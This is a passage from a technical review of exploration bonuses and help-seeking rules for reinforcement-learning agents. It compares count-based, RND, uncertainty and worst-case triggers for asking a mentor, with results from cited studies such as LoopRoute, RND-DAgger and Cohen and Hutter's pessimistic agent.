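In these experiments, the agent learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined runs of about 15 steps, each starting from a stored state. The earlier steps in the redundancy term are also imagined, so the term discourages plans that would test the same thing twice, but it does not record what the agent has visited since the last reset.

Joseph and colleagues gave the agents no reward except the exploration bonus, then measured how often an agent happened to solve the task or how much of the environment it covered. The most informative comparison is with Plan2Explore, which uses the same ensemble as Conditional Information Gain (CIG) but rewards disagreement alone. The other methods included RND, E3B, and APT, which rewards states far from their nearest neighbours. Five of the seven environments also had a version with a distractor, such as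 a floor that changes colour at random whenever the agent takes a particular action. The table gives the outcome for CIG.

| Environment | Without distractor | With distractor |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | About ten times Plan2Explore's successes | Ahead of all others |
| KeyCorridor | Level with APT | Ahead of all others |
| ObstructedMaze | About half of APT's successes | Ahead of all others |
| AntMaze | First to reach its full coverage | Ahead of all others |
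| Button puzzle | Level with two other methods | Behind E3B × Plan2Explore |
| Three cubes | Ahead by the widest margin | Not tested |
| Scene with several objects | Slower than Plan2Explore and RND | Not tested |

CIG had the best overall score but clearly lost in ObstructedMaze without the distractor. The agent there has to find objects scattered over several rooms, which suits APT because it spreads its visits widely. With the distractor, APT's successes fell to nearly zero. In the scene with several objects, most methods covered everything quickly, so avoiding redundant steps brought no advantage.

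In AntMaze, Joseph and colleagues also removed parts of the formula. The agent learned more slowly without the redundancy term, and removing the noise floor as well made no measurable difference. This is good evidence that redundancy with earlier steps matters for exploration, at least where successive steps often test the same thing.

Multiplying E3B's bonus by Plan2Explore's did worse overall than Plan2Explore alone, and E3B alone came last. These results don't contradict those of Henaff and colleagues, because 15 imagined steps give an episodic bonus little history to use, whereas they computed theirs over whole real episodes. The product did do best on the button puzzle with the distractor, and Joseph and colleagues say they can't explain why. They also warn that their method may need too much computation over episodes of hundreds of steps, because the computation grows with the cube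 of the length. CIG's advantage therefore may not carry over to real episodes.

### Redundant data and remaining danger

Henaff and colleagues warn that exploration methods, because they seek out novel states, could cause harm in the real world without safety measures. One might hope to use a combined bonus to make the agent cautious instead, wherever the bonus is high. Joseph and colleagues did not test this, so what follows is an inference from their formula.

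Suppose a household robot drives onto a steep ramp for the first time, and its networks' predictions differ widely, with K = 9. It backs off and returns twenty steps later. In Joseph and colleagues' agent, the networks train only once every 100 real steps, so they have probably learned nothing in between. K is still 9, and the robot is as likely to misjudge the ramp as before. But if the formula included the first attempt among the earlier steps, the reward would fall from 2.30 to 0.64. A robot that was cautious only when the reward exceeded 1 would take care on its first attempt but not on its second.

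The drop in reward for a second crossing is right for an explorer, because that crossing would mostly duplicate data the robot has already stored. But storing data doesn't make the ramp safer until the robot has learned from it. The problem is worse with imagined runs, because the reward falls even if the robot has only imagined the first crossing.

The score for a repeated look also doesn't reflect how little the agent knows. Joseph and colleagues prove that after an exact repeat, the value inside the logarithm lies between n and 2n, however large the disagreement. If K were 900 instead of 9, the reward would be 6.80 for the first look but only 0.69 for the second, barely above the 0.64 for the much better understood state. The simpler products, NovelD and the combined count bonus, both fall to zero on a second visit.

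Using both histories can still make sense for a cautious agent. The uncertainty about the sticking lock depends on lifelong experience, which shows how much locks vary, and on the number of tries in the current house. CIG's subtraction has the same form. It would be correct if the earlier looks were real, the agent had used them to update its predictions through some form of memory, and the ensemble had not also trained on them. If the ensemble had trained on them, and K had already fallen from 9 to 0.9, subtracting the redundancy again would count the same experience twice and reduce the estimate to 0.47.

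Like a lifelong count, the ensemble may fail to detect that the agent does not know a new context. After thousands of houses, all five networks may predict that a lock opens half the time on average. K is then close to zero, and the differences between houses become part of the noise floor.

Learning can also remove the uncertainty without removing the danger. If the robot learns that the ramp tips it over one time in ten, its networks will all predict those odds and K will be small, but it will still fall on one crossing in ten.

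## What each count would do as a rule for asking for help

Under the simplest count-based rule, the agent asks its mentor for help whenever its count for the current state is below m. With m = 3, the mentor chooses the action on the first three visits, and the agent acts alone from the fourth. The lifelong rule uses the count N, and the episodic rule uses N_e. Since N_e never exceeds N, the agent asks under the episodic rule on every visit where it would ask under the lifelong rule, and usually on many more.

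Suppose an environment has 100 states, and the agent visits each of them at least three times in each of 1,000 episodes. With m = 3, the agent makes 300 requests under the lifelong rule, all in the first episode. Under the episodic rule, it makes 300 requests in every episode, or 300,000 in total. If the agent visits each state exactly three times per episode, the mentor makes every decision under this rule. If it visits each state 30 times per episode, the mentor makes a tenth of the decisions in every episode, including the last.

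Many of the extra requests come in states where the agent has the most experience. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), a study of which trained agents make good advisers for others, recorded far more visits to the initial state than to other states, because every episode begins there. An agent following the episodic rule would ask for help there at the start of every episode.

The episodic rule also gives the agent too little help early on. In the version with 30 visits per state, the agent acts alone on its fourth visit to a state in the first episode, after seeing only three of the mentor's choices there. A lifelong rule with m = 3,000 would also lead to 300,000 requests, but all in the first 100 episodes, and the agent would see 3,000 choices per state before acting alone.

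The episodic rule covers all of the lifelong rule's requests only if both use exact counts of the same thing and the same threshold. There are several ways this can fail:

- **Different features.** Never Give Up's embedding may leave out an oncoming car, while its RND part works on the raw image. A street with a car in it can then look familiar to the episodic measure and new to the lifelong one.
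- **Decay.** Suppose a lifelong count loses 1 per cent at every step. If an agent spends the first 50 steps of an episode in a new state and the next 500 elsewhere, N_e is still 50, but the decayed count has fallen to 0.3.
- **Separate thresholds.** If the lifelong threshold is 100 and the episodic one is 3, a state that the agent has visited 50 times, all in this episode, triggers only the lifelong rule.

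### A familiar kind of room in an unfamiliar house

The lifelong rule can fail in the opposite direction when the environment changes. Suppose the household robot works in 200 houses for ten episodes each. Every house has the same five kinds of room, and the robot enters each room at least three times per episode. The table compares three counts, with m = 3.

| What the robot counts | Total requests | Asks in a new house's kitchen? | Asks there again in the next episode? |
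|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of room, over all of training | 15 | Only in the first house | No |
| Kind of room, within the episode | 30,000 | Yes | Yes |
| House and room together, over all of training | 3,000 | Yes | No |

If the robot keeps a lifelong count for "kitchen", it stops asking for help in kitchens after the first house. It won't ask in the two-hundredth kitchen, even if the door that led to a pantry in every earlier house now opens onto the cellar stairs. Counting each combination of house and room fixes this without resetting the count, because the new kitchen starts at zero. The robot also doesn't have to ask again in every episode, and the count is still valid if it returns to a house after a year.

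The repair works only if the robot can tell which house it is in, or at least form a belief about it, as HyperX does. The repair also ignores whatever carries over between houses. The robot would ask three times in each new kitchen even if it only had to turn on a tap, which it has done thousands of times. As with the lava and the locks, a better trigger might use a lifelong count for taps and a separate count for each combination of house and room for where the doors lead.

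### Asking when both signals are high, or when either is

An agent with both signals could ask for help only when both indicate novelty, or whenever either does. If the signals are exact counts of the same states and share a single threshold m, then N_e is below m whenever N is, so requiring both is the same as the lifelong rule and requiring either is the same as the episodic rule. Combining the signals makes a difference only when they measure different things.

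For example, the robot might keep a lifelong count of kinds of object and an episodic count of places in the house. If it reaches an ordinary door in a corridor it hasn't visited today, only the episodic signal is high. If it has passed an unfamiliar machine fifty times today, only the lifelong signal is high. The robot would ask for help in both cases if either signal were enough, but in neither case if both had to be high. A threshold on the product of two novelty bonuses behaves much like requiring both, because one low bonus keeps the product low.

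The choice depends on how much harm a missed request does compared with a needless one. Suppose that the agent needs help on 100 of 10,000 steps, that each signal is high on 90 per cent of those steps and 20 per cent of the rest, and that the two signals' errors are independent.

| Rule | Useful requests | Missed | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high | 81 | 19 | 396 |
| Either signal high | 99 | 1 | 3,564 |

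Switching from "both" to "either" prevents 18 misses but adds 3,168 needless requests, or 176 for each miss prevented. That is worthwhile if a miss could send the robot down the cellar stairs, but not if it only wastes a few steps. Real signals tend to be wrong in the same cases, which reduces the benefit of having two.

*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (2018) describes an "either" rule. An agent looks for a goal inside a building, and during training a hand-written program shows it when to request help. Any one of several conditions justifies a request, such as being at the goal but inclined to move on, having at least as many requests left as steps (and so no reason to save them), or staying at the same viewpoint for a set number of steps. The last condition has little to do with novelty, since by then the agent has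 seen a good deal of that viewpoint.

### Many repeats in one episode

An agent that keeps doing the same thing in the same place may be stuck, which is another reason to ask for help. To catch this, the agent should ask when the count is high, and the count has to be episodic or cover an even shorter period. A robot that has opened the same microwave 10,000 times in training is probably good at it, but if it has opened it ten times in the last minute, it is probably stuck.

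*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a trigger of this kind, called LoopRoute. A fast model called Jev picks each action from a list without first reasoning in words. LoopRoute counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state. If Jev proposes an action that the agent has already taken twice in the same state, a large language model takes over for up to two actions and then hands control back. In one household task, the agent had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. Jev put it in uncooled, then repeatedly examined, opened and closed the microwave. When Jev proposed to examine the microwave for the third time, the language model opened it and took the tomato out. Jev finished the task at step 34. Without help, it had not finished by the 100-step limit.

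In MapReader, a set of text-based navigation tasks, Jev alone solved all 36 tasks in which it did not repeat itself in this way, but only 3 of the 64 in which it did. With LoopRoute, its success rate rose from 39 per cent to an average of 99 per cent across seven language models. Yu and colleagues also tried blocking the repeated actions without calling a language model, which raised the success rate to only 62 per cent. Calling the language model about as often but at random times gave 74 per cent, against 99 for LoopRoute in the same comparison. The random helper took one action at a time instead of up to two, so timing doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, these results are good evidence that repetition is a useful reason to ask for help.

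Whether a state counts as a repeat depends on what it includes. Yu and colleagues leave out the step number, because it changes even when the agent is repeating itself. (The clock in MiniHack made NovelD's episodic count fail for the same reason.) They include the facts the agent has confirmed so far, so repeating an action after those facts have changed doesn't count as a loop.

Other systems use simpler tests:

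- *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defines a repetitive agent as one that calls the same tool with the same arguments on at least three turns in a row. One model did this in 12.4 per cent of its samples.
- The coding agents in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) get a reminder after five identical calls in a row, and any different call ends the streak.
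- *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, looks for three similar actions within a short window. It then asks a model to confirm that the agent is making no progress.

A test for consecutive identical calls would have missed the loop at the microwave, because the agent never took the same action twice in a row. *CANDID* has a separate test for agents that alternate among a few actions.

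A rule that asks for help when an agent is stuck can't replace one that asks when the agent doesn't know enough, because the first rule acts only after something has gone wrong more than once. Yu and colleagues also tested LoopRoute on cooking games, where a mistake can ruin an ingredient for good. Two of the language models each won all 100 games when they made every decision, but only 83 when they took over from Jev after repeats. All 17 of each model's losses followed an irreversible action by Jev. An agent that faces both problems needs a rule that tests for both, such as "ask if N is below 3, or if I have already tried this action here twice in this episode".

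### When visits no longer teach the agent anything

Developers often freeze a network's weights when training ends. After that, the agent's policy doesn't improve no matter how many times it visits a state, so a lifelong count that keeps rising no longer measures what the agent knows.

Suppose an agent with frozen weights meets a state that never came up in training, and visits it five times in each of 100 episodes. It remembers the mentor's answers only until the episode ends. The table shows what happens with m = 3. In the last row, the agent instead stores the answers permanently and can look them up.

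| What the agent counts | Requests in 500 visits | Visits alone, with answers in memory | Visits alone, without answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training visits and all later visits | 3 | 2 | 495 |
| Training visits only | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Training visits and visits in this episode | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Training visits and answers in a permanent store | 3 | 497 | 0 |

The ordinary lifelong count does worst. After three requests, the state permanently counts as familiar, although the agent remembers nothing about it from the second episode onwards. Stopping the count at the end of training is safe but wasteful, because the agent asks again even when it has just heard the answer. Adding N_e to the frozen count works better, because the sum drops at each reset by exactly the number of visits the agent has forgotten, while the familiar room keeps its 10,000 visits from training and triggers no requests.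 In this case, part of the count should restart with each episode, provided the agent's memory lasts until the reset.

LoopRoute's decision models have frozen weights too. The language model's results reach them only through a record of the current task, which lists past actions and confirmed facts. One of the weaker models, Laya, solved none of the 134 household tasks alone and 95.5 per cent with help, but it needed 2,199 language-model requests, compared with 2,941 when the language model did all the tasks by itself. Since Laya's weights never change, there is no reason to expect it to need less help in the next 134 tasks.

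### Asking when the nearest answer is too far away

Some query rules come with proofs. The simplest is to take an action only if the mentor has already taken it in the same state. This is a lifelong count with m = 1, except that it counts the mentor's choices instead of the agent's visits. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, mention this rule as adequate for a weak agent in a simple environment, but reject it for complex environments, where exact states hardly ever recur and an action that was safe before may have become dangerous.

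Plaut and colleagues solve the problem of states that never recur by using distance. Their agent keeps a store of states in which it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar, along with the mentor's choices. At each step it does the following:

1. A default learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
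4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks at random on a small fraction of steps, which gives the default algorithm examples to learn from.

This amounts to asking for help when a count is below one, where the count is the number of stored answers that lie within ε of the current state and agree with the proposed action. Unlike an ordinary visit count, it doesn't increase when the agent visits a state without help, so the agent can't become confident just by surviving. It also differs in that it depends on the proposed action. If the mentor has always turned left at the top of the stairs and the robot proposes to go straight on, the count is zero, however familiar the landing is.

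The method relies on lessons carrying over to nearby states, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, so the distance measure has to place states close together only when lessons carry over between them. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray would normally carry similar risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good encoding would have to place them far apart. The household robot's encoding has to separate two kitchens with different doors in the same way. In effect, the theory assumes a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting them is still a major open problem.

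Local generalization isn't enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that an agent whose requests become a vanishing share of its steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the range of possible inputs into many short sections and makes the right action in each section independent of the right actions in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and a wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong guess adds little risk, but together they leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. The positive results therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough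 to learn from examples.

Under these assumptions, the number of requests over T steps grows no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions in the encoding. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 requests in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. The guarantee is therefore weak for inputs with many dimensions, such as camera images.

The agent never empties its store. If it did so at the start of each of 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, the same formula would give about 178 requests per episode in one dimension, or 178,000 in total instead of 32,000. The agent also asks for help in a new house without a reset, provided the encoding separates houses that differ in ways that matter, because the new house is then far from every stored state.

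### Asking when the worst case looks bad

Cohen and Hutter's agent uses a large set of possible models of the world instead of counts or distances. It starts with a probability for each model and updates these probabilities with everything it observes. It then takes models, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value among them. This value, Y, is on a scale from 0 to 1.

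To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities. It calculates the value X that this mentor would achieve in this world and compares it with Y, the value it assigns to its own plan. It asks for help if X is greater than Y + Z, where Z is a random positive number, or if Y is zero. For example, if X is 0.9, Y is 0.4 and Z is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks when Z is below 0.5, which has a probability of one in four. As the agent learns, its own plan comes to look at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of asking falls to zero.

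The main safety result is that, with a high enough β, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. Consider a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, every observation fits this model as well as it fits the true one, so the evidence never favors the true model over it. If β is high enough to keep this model in the set, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or, if every plan scores zero, asks the mentor for help.

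A count of states gives no such protection. After 10,000 uneventful visits to a room, an agent that relied on this count would not ask for help before pressing a button there that nobody had ever pressed.

The proof gives a probability of at least 1 − (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the probability of the zero-reward model relative to that of the true model. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a β of 0.9999 guarantees at least 90 per cent, but a β of 0.999 guarantees nothing. Letting the mentor act for a long time before the agent takes over would raise w and improve the bound. The larger difficulty is computation, because the agent has to weigh an enormous set of models at every step. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

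A related agent, Mentee, is closer to the exploration bonuses of earlier sections. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, designed it to leave exploration to a mentor. The more information the agent expects to gain from a stretch of exploration, the more likely it is to hand over control. The expected gain depends on everything the agent has observed and shrinks as the agent learns, so the probability of handing over also falls to zero.

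| Agent | Asks when | Main assumptions | What it stores | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | No stored answer with the same action lies within ε, plus some random requests | Local generalization; a known, learnable class of policies; accurate distances | States where it asked because they were unfamiliar, with the answers, and what its default algorithm has learned | Never |
| Cohen and Hutter | A sampled mentor would do much better than the agent's worst case, or the worst case is zero | The true world and mentor are among the models; real rewards stay above zero | The whole history, and probabilities for all models | Never |
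| Mentee, by Cohen and colleagues | More often when exploring promises more information | The true world and mentor are among the models | The whole history, and probabilities for all models | Never |

All three agents use everything they have learned, as a lifelong count does. But the proofs, like Ebtekar and Cohen's, cover only a single unbroken history. Cohen and Hutter's models can depend on the whole history, so in principle they can represent a move to a new house. The agent would then become uncertain again without clearing anything.

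A guarantee can also limit spending rather than harm. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that estimates how much advice would improve its next decision, subtracts a margin for error, and asks only if the result is at least the price of asking. As long as the margin is valid, the agent never pays more for advice than it is worth. If the estimated gain is 0.5 and the price is 0.2, the agent asks when the margin is 0.2 but not when it is 0.4. Margins are usually widest where data are scarce, so this agent may ask least in the most unfamiliar situations. This is sensible when advice is expensive and mistakes do little harm, but a cautious agent would ask more often in unfamiliar situations.

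### Caution without a mentor

If no mentor is available, the agent can still choose not to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that chooses at each step between following an existing policy and doing nothing, which is always safe and earns zero. Following the policy can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount.

A count is a poor trigger for holding back, because the agent learns nothing about a state by doing nothing in it. Suppose it holds back whenever its count for a state is below three. If the count includes visits when it held back, the agent will act on the fourth visit, knowing no more than it did on the first. If the count includes only visits when it acted, the count stays at zero and the agent never acts. Restarting the count each episode would repeat the problem.

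Liaw and Plaut's agent avoids this problem by starting from a situation where the policy is known to work. They assume that rewards change gradually with distance from that situation, so acting in a slightly unfamiliar one can't be disastrous. The agent tries the policy only within a trusted region around the starting point, and stops using it wherever the results show that acting does harm. They prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best possible choices goes to zero when inputs keep coming from the same distribution. But they also prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every input is very far from the familiar region, because the agent then has no safe way to find out whether acting would help.

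## What help-seeking agents have counted, and with what results

Researchers have built agents that use a signal of novelty or uncertainty to decide when to ask for help, and have measured how well the agents learn. Nearly all of these signals cover all of training. They differ mainly in what they count: where the agent has been, what its policy has trained on, or what a mentor has shown it.

### From visit counts to RND

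The most direct use of a visit count comes from da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017), in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Three robot-soccer players learn together to score against a skilled goalkeeper, and each can ask the other two what to do. A player that has visited a state n times asks with probability

(1 + υ)^(−√n),

where υ is a constant, set to 0.5. The probability is 0.67 after one visit, 0.30 after nine and 0.02 after a hundred. Teammates are more likely to answer the more often they have visited the state themselves, and they never answer about a state they have visited only once.

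Here n is a lifelong count, but the rule also has an episodic part, because a player asks about the same state only once per episode. This combination is close to the product of count bonuses that Henaff and colleagues used for exploration. The limit reduces the number of requests, but it leaves the player without help if it returns to a state because the first answer didn't work.

Each player could receive 1,000 answers over 5,000 episodes, enough to guide it through about ten successful episodes. Players using this rule scored significantly more often than players without advice between episodes 1,400 and 1,900, and again after episode 4,000. In a second version, teammates also considered how much the choice of action mattered in that state. That version was better from episode 1,400 to the end and used less than 40 per cent of the answers it was allowed. Da Silva and colleagues describe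 the number of visits as a very coarse estimate of how good the policy is. They measured goals, so the results don't show whether players asked for advice in states where they would otherwise have failed.

*Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists visit counters among current advising strategies, but they need states that repeat. In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019) replaced the count with the prediction error of random network distillation (RND). Three agents in a 10-by-10 grid had to cover three landmarks as quickly as possible. An agent asked for advice when its error for the current state was above 10, and each of the others answered if its own error for that state was below 3. The predictor trained on the same batches of stored experience as the policy, so the error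 for a state fell when the agent learned from it, which could be some time after the visit.

Advice brought modest gains. In a team whose members had each practised on a different kind of layout, the score after 15,000 episodes was 0.75 with a budget of 5,000 requests and 0.66 without advice, where 1 is the best possible. After 20,000 episodes, the scores were 0.89 and 0.86. Advice made little difference in a team of one beginner and two more experienced agents. In the first team, budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and unlimited requests gave identical results because the agents stopped asking once their errors were low, which is desirable only if a low error means the agent can manage alone.

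### A teacher who arrives late

Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020) point out in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* that the error in random network distillation (RND) falls as the student trains, whether or not a teacher has helped. If the teacher is absent at first, the student may settle on a poor policy. By the time the teacher arrives, every state the student meets looks familiar, so it never asks for advice.

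Their solution is to train RND's predictor only on states where the teacher has given advice. They call the resulting error advice novelty. At each step, the student does the following:

1. It computes RND's error for the current state.
2. It asks with a probability equal to that error divided by a threshold η, up to a maximum of 1.
3. If it asks, it takes the teacher's action and immediately trains the predictor on that one state.

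When the student acts alone, the predictor doesn't change, so the state stays as novel as before.

The first test used GridWorld, a set of rooms on a 9-by-9 grid. The student starts each episode in the same corner and has 50 steps to reach a goal in another room, where it earns its only reward. One action in ten goes in a random direction, and stepping into a pit ends the episode. The teacher always takes the shortest path. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, with a budget of 5,000 or 50,000 requests. The teacher was either present from the start or absent until step 25,000.

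Ilhan and colleagues compared advice novelty with four other rules for when a student should ask for advice. The first used state novelty, which is RND's error when the predictor trains on the same batches as the policy. The second used an estimate of uncertainty from the student's own network. Under the third, the student asked at every step until the budget ran out, and under the fourth, it asked at random on half the steps.

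When the teacher arrived late, students that relied on advice novelty learned from it under both budgets, while those that relied on state novelty or network uncertainty failed to learn from it under either. The paper reports these results as learning curves averaged over nine runs. A rough calculation shows how familiar a state can become without any advice. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the student visits the starting corner at least 500 times before the teacher arrives. Under da Silva and colleagues' formula, it would then ask for advice there about once in 8,700 visits, although it had never received any.

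When the teacher was present from the start and the budget was 5,000 requests, every rule worked reasonably well except random asking, which was no better than having no teacher. The goal is many steps away, and a student that follows the teacher only half the time rarely reaches it. With a budget of 50,000 requests, the student that always asked did badly because the teacher made all the student's decisions for the first half of training, so the student had little experience of its own policy.

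The second test used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with the teacher present throughout. The table gives average final scores after 1.5 million steps with a budget of 50,000 requests.

| Game | No teacher | Always ask | Random | Network uncertainty | State novelty | Advice novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 11.3 | 23.7 | 16.0 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Breakout | 54.1 | 59.8 | 86.8 | 86.7 | 92.1 | 97.2 |
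| Freeway | 6.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Seaquest | 5.1 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 34.7 | 39.3 | 43.2 |
| Space Invaders | 124.5 | 127.5 | 126.7 | 129.2 | 127.7 | 126.1 |

None of the differences between state novelty and advice novelty in this table is statistically significant. With 250,000 requests, advice novelty was significantly better in one game, Breakout, and random asking had the second-best average. The evidence for advice novelty therefore comes mainly from the results with the late teacher. Neither test recorded whether the student asked in states where it would have failed.

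### A visit is not a lesson

A visit count shows how often an agent has had the chance to learn something, but it doesn't show whether anyone has taught it the right action. If a state comes up once per episode and the student asks for help only while its lifelong count for that state is below three, a teacher who is absent for the first 500 episodes and present for the next 1,500 will never be asked about it.

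| What the student counts | Requests while the teacher is absent | Requests once the teacher is present |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in all of training | 3 | 0 |
| Visits in the current episode | 500 | 1,500 |
| Answers received in all of training | 500 | 3 |

Restarting the count each episode would stop the student from ignoring the teacher, but the student would then ask 1,500 times for an answer it needs about three times. The lifelong visit count fails here because it counts the wrong events, and restarting it each episode doesn't change which events it counts.

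Counting answers has drawbacks too. A student that has already found the best route by itself will still ask the teacher about every state along it. Ilhan and colleagues also note that following a teacher's actions many times doesn't guarantee that the policy has learned them. Their predictor trains on one state at a time and partly forgets earlier ones, so the student occasionally asks again about states it hasn't met for a while, which they regard as an advantage.

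Some answers also contain no information. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* considers an agent that can estimate the value of every available action. If the adviser's answer is unrelated to the actions' true values, given what the agent has already observed, the agent learns nothing about those values from it. An agent that counted such answers as lessons would become more confident without reason.

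### Novelty relative to an expert's demonstrations

RND-DAgger, which Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, introduced, also measures novelty relative to what a mentor has shown the agent. Its setting is imitation learning, where the agent has no reward and learns to copy an expert's actions. An agent that has only copied good drivers may not know how to recover from a spin, because good drivers rarely spin. RND-DAgger collects the missing demonstrations as follows:

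1. The policy and RND's predictor both train on a small set of expert demonstrations.
2. The agent acts alone while RND's error stays below a threshold, which is twice the predictor's average error on the expert's data.
3. When the error rises above the threshold, the expert takes control, and each of the expert's actions goes into the dataset.
4. The expert hands control back once the error has stayed below the threshold for W steps in a row. This is the minimum demonstration time.
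5. After a fixed number of new expert actions, the policy and the predictor train again on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle repeats.

The dataset grows across all sessions and is never emptied. A bend doesn't become familiar just because the agent has driven through it many times on its own. A demonstration makes it familiar only at the next round of training, when the policy also learns from it. This avoids the problem with the steep ramp in Conditional Information Gain, where novelty could fall before the robot had learned anything.

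Biré and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, a simulated running robot and a three-dimensional maze. They compared it with two methods that look at actions instead of states. Ensemble-DAgger gives the expert control when several copies of the policy disagree, or when their average action differs too much from the expert's. Lazy-DAgger uses only the difference from the expert's action, with separate thresholds for taking control and handing it back. They also included plain copying, where the expert never intervenes. The experts were programs, and the results are averages over eight runs.

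| | RND-DAgger | Ensemble-DAgger | Lazy-DAgger | Plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: success rate | 0.944 | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.883 |
| Racing: handovers to the expert | 368 | 2,785 | 3,437 | None |
| Running: score | 2,490 | 2,489 | 2,314 | 2,455 |
| Running: handovers to the expert | 708 | 1,452 | 312 | None |
| Maze: success rate | 0.717 | 0.626 | 0.575 | 0.367 |
| Maze: handovers to the expert | 1,214 | 2,871 | 1,238 | None |

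RND-DAgger clearly performed better only in the maze, and the minimum demonstration time may account for much of that lead. When Biré and colleagues added the same minimum to Ensemble-DAgger, its success rate in the maze rose to 0.707. The minimum also explains much of the reduction in handovers. Without it, RND-DAgger needed 1,985 handovers in the running task, instead of 708, to reach a similar score.

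The novelty signal's main advantage is that it saves the expert's time. Ensemble-DAgger needs an action from the expert at every step for comparison, including when the agent is in control. In the maze, Ensemble-DAgger took 86 minutes of the expert's time, or 80 with the minimum demonstration time, while RND-DAgger took 27. In a racing test with a human expert, RND-DAgger did about as well as a method in which the human watches continuously and decides when to take over, but it needed much less of the human's time because the game could run at high speed between requests.

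Biré and colleagues also mapped where each method requested help during one racing session. RND-DAgger's requests clustered in two parts of the track that had caused most of the failures, while the other two methods called the expert in many more places. This is some of the best evidence that a novelty signal can locate the situations in which an agent needs help. But the requests don't always come in time. In one illustrated case, the expert takes over after the car has hit a wall. The demonstrations contain few crashes, so a crashed car looks novel, whereas the approach to the wall may have looked normal. A request at that point still helps the agent learn to recover. Biré and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may be unable to take over at once, and suggest trying to predict requests.

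In the racing game, the predictor's input included ten earlier frames as well as the current state. A car close to a wall may be safe, but it is probably in trouble if it has been heading for the wall for several frames. The novelty measure was still lifelong, but it applied to a short piece of the episode instead of a single moment. In the running task, however, a longer input lowered the score from 2,490 to 2,172.

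### Asking where outcomes vary

Instead of measuring novelty, an agent can ask for help where its results are unpredictable. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, use the variance of the return, which is the total reward from the current state onwards. During training, the agent learns the average return, Q, and the average squared return, M. The variance is

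M − Q².

Suppose that half the time the agent reaches a goal worth 1, and otherwise it gets nothing. Then Q and M are both 0.5, and the variance is 0.25. The variance is still 0.25 after ten thousand visits, because it measures how much the results vary, not how much the agent has left to learn. The agent estimates the variance from all of its training and asks the expert when the estimate exceeds a threshold.

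The tests used three grid worlds. In two, the agent knew its position but often slipped in a random direction, while the expert never slipped. In the third, the agent saw only the 5-by-5 patch around it, and some places looked identical. Singi and colleagues compared the estimated variances with those measured in repeated simulations. The agent's list of the ten states with the highest variance was 80, 60 and 70 per cent correct in the three worlds. Variance was high near traps and in places that looked alike, so the agent tended to ask for help where a wrong move would have serious consequences.

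The variance-based agent never called the expert during training. Singi and colleagues compared it with agents that learned when to call by being penalized for each call. In the slippery worlds, each of these penalty-based agents made about 70,000 calls during training. The two methods did about equally well in the world with traps. The penalty-based agent did better in a world with a risky shortcut, because it learned to head for places where it could get help. The variance-based agent did better in the world with the limited view when it could make three to eight calls.

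In that last world, a lifelong count of observations misses one kind of ignorance. A patch that appears in two places may have a very high count even though the agent still doesn't know which place it is in. The variance of the return is high if the same action leads to the goal from one place and to a dead end from the other. But the variance misses cases that a count would catch. If the agent fails in the same way every time, its return never varies and it won't ask for help. It also won't ask in a state it has never visited if the estimates of Q and M both start at zero.

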